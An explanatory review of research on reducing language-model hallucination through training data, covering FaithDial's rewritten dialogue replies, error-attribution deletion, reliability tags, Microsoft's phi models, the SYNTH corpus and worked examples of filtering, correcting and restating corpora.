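Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked whether chatbots hallucinate because of their data or their design. They studied three sets of conversations, including Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person asks about a topic and another replies using a passage from Wikipedia. Two linguists checked 200 of the replies and found that 62% contained something the passage did not support. About half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Some of the unsupported statements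 may have been true, so the 62% does not measure how many replies were false.

The researchers trained three models on these conversations. GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, more than the people it learned from. DoHA, which processes the passage separately from the conversation, hallucinated in 68.5%. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added tags that steer it towards the passage, hallucinated in 36.0%, but another 42% of its replies were faithful to the passage but unhelpful, often because they copied it without responding to the question. The same training data led to very different rates, so the data can't be the only cause. On the other two datasets, all three models hallucinated more than the people had.

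Many of the same researchers then corrected the data. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), trained workers rewrote 21,447 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, or 84.7% of the replies in the conversations used. When one questioner asks whether the other speaker surfs, the original reply is "I absolutely love to surf", followed by a description of riding a wave. In the corrected reply, the speaker says it is a bot and cannot surf, then offers a fact about surfing from the passage. The researchers chose to rewrite replies because deleting them would have broken up the conversations.

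Correcting the training data raised its share of faithful replies from 20.9% to 94.4%. Human raters found that Google's T5 model hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original conversations and in 23.2% after training on the corrected ones. An automatic detector measured a drop from 46.5% to 4.3%. The human figures are more trustworthy because the researchers had trained the detector on labels from the same project.

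About 5.6% of replies in the corrected data still contained unsupported material, but the model trained on that data hallucinated in more than a fifth of its replies, about four times as often. Pretraining on web text may explain some of the difference. Extra training to tell faithful replies from unfaithful ones reduced the rate only to 19.9%.

The corrected conversations also included many replies that admit ignorance, and models learned to do the same. The best model trained on them dealt appropriately with 83.2% of 200 questions that couldn't be answered from the passage, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations. The two models used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole gap. The corrected conversations also reduced hallucination on a dataset of conversations about films, where T5 hallucinated in 68.4% of its replies after training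 on that dataset's own uncorrected conversations and in 48.4% after training only on the corrected Wikipedia ones.

### Deleting bad examples or labelling them

Rewriting every reply is expensive, so other researchers have tried to find and delete the examples that do the most harm. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, start from a few of a model's own mistakes. For news summaries, they took 20 that named a person who did not appear in the article, and corrected them by hand. They briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected summaries and another on the faulty ones. Each training example then received a score:

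score = loss under the corrected copy − loss under the faulty copy

A high score means an example became harder to predict once the model had learned to avoid the mistake, which suggests the example had encouraged that mistake. The researchers trained a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples, used it to rate the whole dataset, deleted the worst-rated examples and retrained the model.

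The method was first tested on news summaries with planted false statements, such as England replaced with China. It found these with an average precision of 93%, compared with 13% for the next best approach, an ordinary word search. When a model was trained on real summaries from the *New York Times*, 18.05% of the summaries it wrote named someone missing from the article. Using the method to delete 20,000 training examples lowered this to 11.90%, and deleting 50,000 lowered it to 5.24%. A simpler program that deleted every example with an unsupported name removed 23,000 and reached 7.14%. The method therefore probably deleted many sound examples to get its best result, and the model's summaries became slightly less similar to those written by people.

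Ladhak and colleagues also tested their method on the restaurant data, where five corrected mistakes were enough to reduce the error rate from 6.08% to 2.76%. Deleting every example that Dušek and colleagues' program would have corrected reduced it to 1.43%. Ladhak and colleagues warn that their method assumes errors come from flaws in the data, so it may do little for a dataset that is already clean.

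Removing most of a noisy dataset can make a model less informative without making it much more accurate. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) used WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with short biographies. An earlier study had found that 62% of the biographies contained information that was not in their tables. Filippova trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of the data. The precision of its statements, measured automatically, was 76.3%, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on all the data, but its coverage of the relevant facts was 37.7%, compared with 42.0%.

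Filippova got better results by keeping all the training biographies and labelling them. Each biography received one of five tags according to how much of it the table seemed not to support. After training, she had the model write at the cleanest level. Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% or 66% for the tagged models, depending on how she estimated the unsupported content. The method that scored 66%, which lost no coverage, compared a model that was given the table with one that wasn't, and treated a word as unsupported if the model without the table predicted it better.

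If a developer labelled a web corpus by reliability in the same way, the model would have to remember which of its facts came from unreliable text, whereas WikiBio's tags only have to change how a model writes from a table in its input. Penman's finding that models absorb claims from documents labelled as fiction suggests that labelling would be much harder to make work for a web corpus.

### Why cleaning works best on narrow tasks

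In all these tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs. A system that describes restaurants can be right about one that opened yesterday, because the list gives its name and price range. The system doesn't need to have read about the restaurant, so the once-seen rate doesn't limit its accuracy.

A model also learns general habits from flawed data. If people add details that a passage doesn't support, the model learns to add details whatever the passage is about. Training on corrected examples teaches it to avoid this, even on passages it has never seen, as the results on film conversations show. By contrast, correcting a stranger's birthday on a web page teaches the model only that birthday.

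Deleting training examples for a narrow task does little harm as long as enough remain to teach the skill, but deleting a page from a pretraining corpus may remove the only statement of a fact.

Checking is also easier, because a program can compare a description with a list of eight facts or look for a summary's names in the article. Dušek and colleagues could also make a false description true by changing the list, which nobody can do for a false claim about the real world.

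### Models trained on chosen or machine-written text

Microsoft's phi models are among the best-known attempts to train general-purpose models on better text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), which introduced phi-1.5, describes training on about 27 billion tokens. Of these, 6 billion were filtered code, and language models wrote the rest. Much of the model-written text resembled textbooks and covered 20,000 chosen topics. Such a corpus could contain very few falsehoods and still omit most of what people might ask about.

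*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares a 13-billion-parameter model, trained only on synthetic text during the development of phi-4, with an earlier phi model of similar size that had also trained on web text. The synthetic-only model equalled or beat the older one on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a trivia test. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training data, the gap was 7.7 points. The paper also reports that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but gives no rate.

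In another comparison, they trained a smaller model mostly on synthetic text and web pages, using either rewritten pages or pages that were filtered but not rewritten. The model scored 10.6 points higher on TriviaQA with the filtered pages, which evidently contain facts that the rewritten ones leave out. For phi-4 itself, Abdin and colleagues chose a mixture of 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources.

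Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, does better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions, but it scores 3.0 on SimpleQA against GPT-4o's 39.4. Size explains much of this gap, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scores only 5.4.

The low score also reflects abstention. The base model had scored higher than Qwen, but Microsoft's post-training included examples that taught phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions as this training went on. The reported score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts, and deducts nothing for wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts every question and gets 5% right, which earns a score of 5. If it learns to decline 80% of the questions and now gets 2% of all questions right, its score drops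 to about 3.3, even though its wrong answers have fallen from 95% to 18%. Abdin and colleagues reasonably consider phi-4's behaviour better after post-training, despite the lower score.

Microsoft chose phi-4's training text carefully, but the model still fabricates information. When someone asks "Who is X?" about a plausible but unknown name, it sometimes invents a biography. The Microsoft researchers attribute this to the model's size and say that a search engine would reduce such errors but could not eliminate them.

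*SYNTH* (2025), the company Pleias's announcement of a training corpus, describes something closer to error-free data. The corpus is based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers have selected as the most important, plus material from specialised fields. Language models turned these into questions, explanations, conversations and exercises. According to the announcement, a reader could trace every factual claim in the generated text to an encyclopaedic source. Pleias trained two small models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this text, and reports that the larger, Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, was the best of its size on three standard tests.

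None of the three tests measures how often a model makes things up, and the announcement gives no rate of false answers or abstentions. Researchers could use the corpus to measure both by asking Baguettotron about facts in the 50,000 articles and about facts that only other Wikipedia articles contain. Errors would mostly be misrecalls on the first set and fabrications on the second.

### Quality filters and fact checks

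Developers describe their training data as clean or high-quality, but this rarely means that anyone has checked the facts. To choose web pages for phi-4, Microsoft used small classifiers, trained on about a million ratings by language models, to find pages rich in information and reasoning. A well-argued page could score highly despite a wrong date, while a local notice that correctly gave a little-known person's date of birth probably would not. The classifiers also favoured science and technology so heavily that the researchers needed a separate process to find good pages about history, travel and the arts.

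Abdin and colleagues did check some content. They ran code to see whether it worked, and asked models to criticise and revise their own text for accuracy. Many of the questions they had collected from the web came with inaccurate answers, so they had a model answer each question several times and kept the most common answer.

Majority voting removes random errors, but it can reinforce a mistake that most of the answers share. If a model answers a question falsely 30% of the time and truthfully otherwise, the most common of five independent answers is false only 16% of the time. If the model has absorbed a popular myth and gives the false answer 70% of the time, that figure rises to 84%. Voting also doesn't help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a model that is guessing will give different dates.

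Abdin and colleagues found that minor errors in the web pages they used to generate synthetic text caused severe problems in that text, and they put great effort into cleaning the pages. A corpus written from trusted sources, such as *SYNTH*, avoids some of these errors, but a claim traceable to Wikipedia can still be false if the article is wrong or the model made a mistake when rewriting it. Pleias used formal checks and language models acting as judges on some of its text.

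None of these projects compared the false answers of two otherwise identical models, one trained on a corpus of verified statements and the other on the uncorrected version. A fair comparison would need both corpora to cover the same facts equally often, because the phi-4 results show how strongly coverage affects a model's knowledge. It would also need to count abstentions and include both base models and models with the same post-training.

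### How filtering can leave facts with less support

A filter that deletes only bad pages can still make the remaining facts harder to learn. Suppose a small corpus mentions facts 100 times. Ten facts appear once, 15 appear twice and ten appear six times, so the once-seen rate is 10%. The developer then removes a website that has many errors but also contains one of the two mentions of each of the 15 facts that appear twice. The corpus now has 85 mentions, and 25 of them are of once-seen facts, so the once-seen rate rises to 29%.

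The effect depends on which mentions the filter removes:

| What the filter removes | Mentions left | Once-seen facts | Once-seen rate | Different facts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 10% | 35 |
| One mention of each fact that appears six times | 90 | 10 | 11% | 35 |
| One mention of each fact that appears twice | 85 | 25 | 29% | 35 |
| Every fact that appears once | 90 | 0 | 0% | 25 |

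Removing the website leaves all 35 facts in the corpus, so it does not make 19% more of the model's statements false. The practical danger is that the model will recall facts incorrectly, since models learn facts more slowly when they see them less often.

The last row is more worrying, although its once-seen rate is zero. A filter that favours well-known subjects could delete every obscure fact and make the corpus look ideal by this measure. The model would then have no information to draw on when asked about the ten missing facts, like the small models Zucchet and colleagues tested on people outside their training data. Anyone who filters a corpus should therefore track how many different facts it loses as well as the once-seen rate.

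### Deleting, correcting and restating

A developer who has found falsehoods in a corpus can delete them, replace them with the truth, or leave them and add more true statements. Suppose that 70 of the 100 passages on some question give a false answer, and that the model reproduces whatever balance the treatment leaves:

| Treatment | False passages | True passages | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
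| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Delete 90% of the false passages | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Correct 90% of the false passages | 7 | 93 | 7% |
| Restate each true passage in two more wordings | 70 | 90 | 44% |

Correction works best here because each change removes a false passage and adds a true one. It also requires the most knowledge, since the developer must know the right answer as well as recognise the wrong one. The restaurant data are consistent with this ranking, since Dušek and colleagues' corrections removed a larger share of errors than deletion did in Ladhak and colleagues' experiment, but the two groups used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

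If the false passage was the only one on its subject, only correcting it gives the model something true to learn. Neither deleting nor correcting false passages does much to reduce misrecalls.

Restating is the treatment that helps with misrecalls, because varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve. In the invented count of 100 traced errors, it could help with the 40 about facts that the corpus stated only correctly. Abdin and colleagues similarly argue that if a fact appears only in web forums, a model may assign it a low probability in a conversation with a user, and that restating it in the style of a chatbot's answer makes it easier to retrieve.

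But restating helps against copied falsehoods only if the developer restates the true passages and not the false ones. If a program rewrites all 100 passages in two more wordings, the corpus contains 210 false passages and 90 true ones, so 70% are still false. The model may even become better at retrieving the falsehood.
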